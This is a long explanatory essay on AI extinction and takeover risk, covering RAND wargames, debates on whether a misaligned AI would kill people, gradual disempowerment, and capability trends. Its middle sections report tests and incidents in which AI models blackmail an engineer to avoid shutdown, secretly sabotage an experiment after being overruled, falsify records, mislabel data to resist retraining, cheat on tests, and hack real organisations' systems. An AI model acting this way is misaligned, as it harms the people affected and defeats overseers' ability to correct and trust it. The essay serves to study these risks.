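The full report is less reassuring than Vermeer's summary, which is that wiping out humanity would be very hard but not impossible. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule it out with disease. They called the climate scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. They also warned that an attacker could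 combine methods, so that each would have to do less, and that a small surviving population might not get through the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, reports that some natural cataclysms of the distant past might have wiped out humans had they happened today.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and a way to keep running without people. It would need the last because killing most of humanity would also kill most of the people who run power stations and data centres, and the AI would still have to find the survivors.

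Vermeer recommended having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics, all of which would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person. He did not conclude that countries should stop developing AI, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

### What a superintelligence could do that today's AI could not

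*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, objected that an AI would not need to start by killing people. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way, the paper argued, could then cause extinction by any method, even if it took centuries. The Observatory also saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods chosen by people much less intelligent than it. A commenter complained that the reply gave no example of another method.

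An AI that already ruled the world would face far fewer obstacles to killing everyone than the one the RAND team imagined, which had to work in secret against a world that would stop it if it could. But the Dutch example also shows that once a conqueror has enough power, who lives depends largely on what the conqueror wants. Most Dutch people survived the occupation, while the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

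Several of RAND's conclusions depend on today's technology. AI now needs people to maintain its hardware, but capable enough robots could do that work, and they could also reach isolated communities. We can infer little about future weapons from the limits of existing nuclear arsenals. Most importantly, RAND concluded that extinction could not happen by accident in any of its scenarios. This is plausible for an AI with roughly today's industry, but much less so for an AI economy large enough to alter the whole planet, which could make Earth uninhabitable without anyone intending it.

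An AI that aims to keep running should need to become self-sufficient before killing the people it depends on, however intelligent it is. Killing everyone should also remain a bigger task than taking control. A superintelligence might find both easy, but it would still need a reason to kill scattered people who posed no threat, unless its other activities killed them anyway.

### Why an AI in control might kill people

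In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an AI completely indifferent to people would have several reasons to kill them. Living things contain energy and materials that the AI could use for something else. It might also surround the sun to collect all its energy, which would freeze Earth. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a dangerous rival.

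Soares compared people to horses. The horse population fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. He thought people would survive similarly if an AI liked having them around, but that developers don't know how to make an AI that would.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, replied in the comments. He thought that a takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people, but that Soares had given the wrong reasons. He guessed that killing everyone would increase the resources available to the AI by between a trillionth and a billionth. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to expand its industry carefully enough to keep Earth habitable. Christiano guessed that this would add about a month, which is very little for a system that could use the rest of the universe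 for billions of years.

If keeping people alive took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, a very slight preference for doing so could be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and many other things that do little for them. Christiano saw plenty of ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it, and no good argument for being confident that it wouldn't.

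Christiano considered conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that was only just strong enough to take over might kill many people to make others back down, or because it had no other way to be sure of winning. If several AI systems were fighting one another, a few days' delay could make one of them lose the war, even though it would make almost no difference to AI systems as a whole. An AI might also have a particular use for Earth, such as turning it into one giant data centre, or it might dislike people.

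Carl Shulman, another researcher, wrote in response to the argument about rivals that an established superintelligence could assign several AI guards to every person, and that running them would not cost much more than feeding the people they guarded. This makes the argument much weaker once the AI is secure, but it is still strong during the takeover itself, when the AI might lose. The weakest AI capable of taking over may therefore have the most reason to kill people, although RAND's analysis suggests that it would also have the most trouble killing everyone.

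Soares answered that his post was about an AI with no concern for people, and that whether an AI would have any was a separate question. He thought that making an AI care even slightly was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to replace people with whatever it liked better, as someone fond of wolves may end up breeding dogs.

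Shulman also objected to how Soares and Yudkowsky described the danger to the public. Most people, he argued, care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who gets the distant galaxies. Telling them that death is nearly certain could therefore mislead them if the better-supported claim is that humanity would lose its future. He compared this to a climate activist saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone.

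### How much concern would be enough

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part in that exchange, described three ways in which people might die: the AI kills them to win or keep power, its industry kills them as a side effect, or it actively wants them dead, which he thought unlikely. Like Christiano, he estimated that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach.

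Greenblatt described three situations in which an AI's slight concern for people would not be enough to protect them from industrial growth. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. Several AIs might be racing to expand and be unable to agree to slow down. Or an AI might never get round to protecting people, just as people and large organisations often neglect low priorities. Slight concern might also protect people but little else; for example, an AI could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

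An AI might also spare people as part of a bargain. Greenblatt suggested that it could meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. He also took seriously a stranger idea called acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. An AI might then spare people because it expects beings elsewhere to reward AIs that do. These ideas are hard to assess, and they would give an AI a reason to spare people only if it took them seriously too.

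Greenblatt's rough estimate was a 25% chance of literal extinction if misaligned AI took over, and he expected about half of all people to die on average. He used "literal extinction" in an unusual sense, counting people as dead if an AI changed their minds so much, without their consent, that they became very different people. A reader who accepted his basic reasoning put the chance of an AI caring even a little about people at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that if developers had managed to instil real concern for people, there probably would not have been a takeover.

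That objection seems too strong. An AI could care slightly about people and still care much more about something else, and today's language models learn from human writing, which is full of concern for people. But the claim that an AI would give up little by sparing people also has a problem, because a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy. An AI that valued every extra star as much as the last would give up a galaxy to keep people alive only if it valued their survival more. The claim works better for an AI that, like most people, values each additional amount of something less as it gets more.

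Neither side can measure how much a future superintelligence would care about people, so it is hard to justify near-certainty that everyone would die after a takeover or that some people would survive. Greenblatt thought the answer should make little difference to what people do now, because losing control permanently would be terrible either way.

### "Most people could die"

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the directors of the company behind ChatGPT. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it without more robust alignment. He added, "If that happens then most people could die." Axios quoted the warning in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an article about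 the odds of human extinction.

Christiano's claim is weaker than a prediction of extinction. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, but says only that mass death could follow. The death of "most people" would also fall short of extinction. If 99% of people died, about 82 million would be left, roughly the population of Germany today.

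He also put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but gave no separate figure for extinction. Quoting these figures as the chance that AI will kill everyone means assuming that loss of control always leads to extinction, an assumption Christiano has argued against since at least 2023.

He has also long doubted that the danger would arrive as a sudden attack. Fortune (2023) reported his view that people were more likely to die after society had become unable to function without AI. People would then be very vulnerable if a powerful AI stopped acting in their interests. Other researchers think that growing dependence could ruin humanity even if no AI ever turned on people.

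### Disempowerment without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems have always needed people to function. They argue that if AI removes that need, the systems could stop serving human interests even if every AI does what its owner asks.

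In today's economy, a café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because someone pays them to work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly every job, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, so even managers who would prefer to employ people would come under pressure to replace them. Wages would fall, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

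Governments change in a similar way. They have needed people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, which Kulveit and colleagues argue gave them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines doing its work, has less reason to do either. Culture also loses a safeguard. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

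These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion, making it harder for voters to use the state to protect their place in the economy. The laws these companies obtain could make them richer still, and each year people would have less money and influence to reverse the process.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, perhaps living on investments or state payments, but no longer decide where the economy or society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in what looks like a booming economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same process continuing until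 people can't afford what they need to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues write that a gradual AI takeover "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". One of them went further in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, suggesting that disempowerment and extinction might be more likely than not. That estimate covered both sudden and gradual takeovers.

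The step from poverty to extinction is the least developed part of the argument. People without wages can live on savings, public support or food they grow themselves. Everyone would die only if AI-run businesses or governments took nearly all the land and energy that people need, and nobody with enough power to set some aside was willing to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources, while Christiano claims that sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources. Both can be true, because people use a lot of the land and energy on Earth but only a tiny fraction of what an AI civilisation could find in space. People may therefore be in most danger while the AI economy is growing very fast but still depends mainly on Earth.

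Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenario leaves out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the process could speed up, but none in which it could provoke a reaction that slows or reverses it. Major conflict would probably break out in a society where most people were losing their income and influence, and Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause serious upheaval before such AI exists.

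This criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that people would have to resist through governments and culture, which companies that profit from AI would also be influencing. But Jedlička is right that a smooth decline with little opposition is only one possibility. Resistance would work best early on, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. It could also lead to a war, which might kill many more people than the decline itself.

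### People using AI to kill

Misuse of AI does not require a takeover or a gradual loss of human influence. The RAND report, as quoted by the Existential Risk Observatory, describes it as plausible that various human actors could one day attack with a new pathogen.

Human attackers have some of what Vermeer's team thought an AI would need, since they can supply the objective and do physical work. But they would find it harder than an AI would to kill the last survivors. They are vulnerable to disease and famine too, and they would have to keep hunting for isolated communities while the society that supplied them fell apart. Few groups would want to kill everyone, including themselves. Misuse therefore looks like an easier way than takeover to kill millions or even billions of people, but a harder way to cause extinction, unless the attackers had AI systems that could continue without them.

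War could kill on that scale without anyone wanting to end humanity. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes several ways AI might make a great-power war more likely or deadlier. Countries might believe that whoever gets the best AI will dominate the rest, which would give them more reason to fight. AI could speed up the development of weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, and errors by automated systems could escalate a crisis that people would have defused. Judging by RAND's analysis, a war fought with today's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, so the risk of extinction from war depends heavily on what new weapons AI helps create.

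## How AI models behave in tests and in use

If the takeover argument is right, existing systems should show early signs of the problem. Training should sometimes leave a model with aims or habits its developers did not intend, and a model working on its own should sometimes put its task or its own survival ahead of the people it works for. Researchers look for such behavior mostly by placing models in invented situations and counting how often it occurs.

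### Simulated workplaces

In the best-known test, from 2025, Anthropic had AI models handle email in a fictional organisation. The messages revealed that an engineer was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that reasoned that it had been instructed to serve American interests and could not do so after a shutdown. The takeover argument gives the same reason for expecting AI to resist being switched off.

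Anthropic has since reported large improvements on this test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other failures in models from six companies. In one scenario, the model works for an AI company that is preparing an experiment on an AI system. The model has objected that the experiment would remove the system's ability to withdraw consent, and its manager has overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Nine models openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 5 to 13 of their runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. The only other model that hid its interference was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which did so in one run.

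These counts do not measure how often models would do this at a real company. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they adjusted the scenario while trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output also included a remark that the situation might be a test.

In another scenario, a founder who is closing his company wants to hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records for him in all 20 runs, while two other models never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with them in 13 runs, but in another run it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Helping with the fraud is closer to misuse than to takeover. A model that covers up a fraud in one run and exposes it in another also doesn't seem much like the AI in the takeover argument, which pursues its goals consistently.

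A simpler experiment in the same study provides better evidence that models sometimes protect their values. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. They asked other models to label whether Sonnet had complied, and the correct answer was always "no". When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that Anthropic would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When it was told instead that a "yes" would discourage compliance, the figure fell to 3%. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both cases, so the expected effect on training must have influenced the labels. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label less often when it could decline to answer, but still did so 17% of the time.

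Omohundro predicted that machines would protect their goals, and this is a small example, though many people would sympathise with the goal. Models from other companies gave the wrong label at most 14% of the time. But the transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to hold, and nobody searched equally hard for cases that would lead the other models to mislabel.

### How bad behaviour spreads

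The takeover argument also assumes that training can produce something quite different from what developers wanted. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this that they found by accident. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also began to give alarming answers to unrelated questions. It praised Nazi ideology, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. On eight questions chosen to reveal such behaviour, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

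Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the code mattered, as if the model had learned to play the sort of assistant who would secretly sabotage a user. Later studies they cite found that this kind of training strengthens a "toxic persona" pattern inside models, and that a little further training on harmless examples noticeably reduced the bad behaviour.

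This result is strong evidence that developers cannot reliably predict what a model will learn. It is weaker evidence for an AI takeover, because the model's bad answers were scattered across many subjects and served no particular goal. Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

Bad behaviour can spread from one AI agent to another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code just to get past the tests, and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see that a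 teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Vaid thinks acceptance works as permission. When lone agents learned that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent cheat. But agents can also learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which may be why they often copied even rejected cheats.

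These experiments give some reason to doubt that other AI systems would reliably help people resist a takeover, since agents can copy one another's cheating. They also give some reason for hope. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, all the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

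### Whether good behaviour spreads too

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on good behaviour can also carry over to new situations. Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

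The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The AI in these conversations only talks and has no temptation to resist, so the model could not have succeeded by memorising the right response to the test.

A model can score well on a safety test by memorising how to behave in similar situations, and this can make it look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

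Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail happened because Anthropic had mostly taught its models how to behave in conversation and had given them little practice at acting on their own. In the tests, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned about AI from human writing, including science fiction in which AI turns on people. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training an experimental model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

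This makes the comparison between training and evolution less worrying, because the developers noticed that training had not produced the behaviour they intended and found a way to bring it closer. It doesn't show that they can always do so. Kutasov and colleagues could not rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they had not tested, and they do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. They call aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

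### Lessons from ape language

In the 1960s two researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Other apes seemed to do even better, and some scientists thought they would soon be able to talk to animals. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace went through the recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted everything instead of picking out the best moments. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it and that much of what Nim signed was a jumble of requests for food, and funding for the field collapsed.

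Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that researchers studying AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues misaligned goals, have been making similar mistakes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they take the risk seriously. But they found that many studies relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions, and didn't define what would count as scheming. Researchers also tended to write as if models had human beliefs and desires.

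Suppose someone tells a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then tells it to shut down. If it sometimes carries on, people may report that AI resists being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another is better, which nobody would treat as evidence about human extinction.

The blackmail test is open to this criticism. Its designers acknowledged that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as later saying that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. That is a reasonable aim, but a test designed to be vivid is a poor guide to how often models behave this way.

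Summerfield and colleagues also considered three replies that other researchers might make. The first is that a single bad example is enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. They answered that nobody can tell a tendency from a fluke without repeating the test, just as one wrong call doesn't show that a tennis player is a cheat. The second is that models' written reasoning shows them scheming. They called this suggestive, but noted that the written reasoning may reflect only part of what determines a model's answer. They accepted the third, that AI is improving quickly in a way that apes were not, so waiting for perfect experiments has a downside.

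The criticism applies much less to the best of the later experiments. Betley's team trained comparison models, Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance, and Lynch's team changed only the stated consequence of a label. None of these results depends on whether a model has beliefs or desires.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model in an invented scenario to an actor playing a gangster, since the gangster's crimes are little evidence of what the actor is like. This comparison is less reassuring when the model has access to real computers, because it can then do real damage while treating the situation as fiction, as happened in 2026.

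### Incidents on real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and in August it found a fourth. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. The instructions described a fictional target and said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Nobody had told the models to attack real organisations, but the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

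Claude Opus 4.7 identified a company it had found as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

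Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that they were also failures of alignment. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

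Mythos 5 also looked for cryptocurrency, but only to pay for something it needed for the exercise. This is a small example of the resource-gathering that instrumental convergence predicts. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or had worked with other AI systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic has an interest in how these incidents look, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigate them.

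Some habits that researchers study in the laboratory may make such incidents more likely. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of another incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of the released Claude models it tested attacked the simulated platform, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs.

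At least one incident occurred in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues report that an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into changing his mind. This resembles the blackmail test, except that no researcher had designed the situation to provoke such behaviour. A single incident can't show how common the behaviour is.

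These incidents fall well short of a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that current systems lack the abilities they would need to operate outside anyone's control, according to Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026). It also found them improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously and carrying out long tasks. The report came out in February, before Anthropic disclosed its incidents, but the incidents don't contradict it. They look like what Stix and colleagues call "deviation", the mildest degree of loss of control. But even a mild problem can keep doing harm until someone notices it, and Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August.

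### From today's models to a superintelligence

Several of these tests show that failures are possible, and they give good support to the premise that training does not reliably produce what developers intend. The evidence that AI systems seek power is much weaker, because the models that did the most damage were working to complete a task someone had given them.

Good results are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with records in the fraud scenario, but it had only 20 chances. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is

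(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model completes 20 test runs without misbehaving, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only misbehaviour rates above about 14%, so it could still misbehave quite often. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million clean runs. Even that might not be enough for a system that could cause extinction.

Those runs would also have to resemble the situations the system later faces. Anthropic's pre-release tests of its models never included a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. A superintelligence would have options that no earlier system had, so its developers would find it harder to think of every situation worth testing. It would probably also be better than earlier systems at recognising a test.

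The results so far also don't show behaviour getting steadily better or worse as models become more capable, so there is no clear trend to extend to a superintelligence. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful in 22% of runs, the more capable Mythos 5 in 82%, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. The exact figures are hard to interpret because the models that misbehaved generally wrote that the situation was fake, which was true in this simulation. Tests on today's models would be an especially weak guide to a superintelligence if AI systems went through many generations of improvement before people could test them again.

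## How fast AI is improving and spreading

If AI progress is fast, developers will have less time to test each generation, and even less if AI systems do most of the research themselves. Measurements show rapid progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. Adoption has been more uneven.

### METR's time horizon

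The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours.

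To estimate the horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is an average of the successful attempts. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. If *t* is the length and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

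P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When the task length *t* equals the 50% horizon *h*, the model's chance of success is 1/2. β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, which matters to anyone who needs a model to be reliable. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *h*/4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 but a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so the longest would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. Growth has also sped up. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found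 that horizons had doubled every seven months for models released since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

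Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that raising AI's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. The difference in difficulty can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the leading models had already passed the easier range by then.

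### How much the trend says about real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or its customers. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do every job. It has found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons differ enormously between fields.

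Part of the reason is that companies can train AI by automatically rewarding code that runs or a correct mathematical answer, but a good choice of research direction is harder to reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's newer tests include some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful. Kinniment and colleagues did find, however, that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

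*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply horizons in real work of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The 80% standard accounts for some of that gap. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so their horizon at 50% reliability is probably closer to two hours than to 12 minutes. Success seems to fall slowly as real tasks get longer, which suggests that models often fail for reasons other than length. They may lack context, or the task may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Naam also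 found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That slower growth is a better argument against the forecasts, though it covers only four months.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence that AI is accelerating its own development comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

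Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it had not set out to confirm a belief it already held.

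Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than that AI builds them alone. His remark is also weaker evidence than an outside study based on internal data would be.

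In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. AI helps OpenAI's staff write more code and run more experiments, but the company doesn't expect overall progress to speed up by as much, because research has other bottlenecks. People still choose the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing.

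Computing power is probably one of those bottlenecks. AI could look for better algorithms without new data centres, but it would still need computers to test those algorithms.

Even full automation of AI research might not produce the intelligence explosion that Good imagined. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Progress can keep accelerating without more chips only if the gain from each turn of the loop outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Davidson took the Anthropic findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

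The findings weaken Thorstad's objection that the slowest part of research limits the whole. If AI has already roughly doubled the pace of research, a chip shortage did not prevent that. The shortage could still prevent the next tenfold increase, once there are far more AI researchers than computers for their experiments. Amadori and colleagues describe the hope that AI would ease this shortage by designing faster chips and helping to produce them, but building factories takes time.

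### Adoption, and AI as a normal technology

People have taken up AI much faster for some purposes than for others. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) review their own earlier forecast and find that agents sold as personal assistants struggled to attract many users in 2025. They also cite Anthropic's announcement that use of its programming tool, Claude Code, had grown more than tenfold in three months.

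The evidence on jobs is mixed, and the best-known studies predate today's models. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. The same year, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark. Both findings could be right, since firms may stop hiring beginners long before they cut wages.

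In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would transform the economy slowly, over decades. They argued that after a better model is invented, companies still have to build useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Electric motors did little for factories at first, because owners mostly put one where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous to be among the slowest to change.

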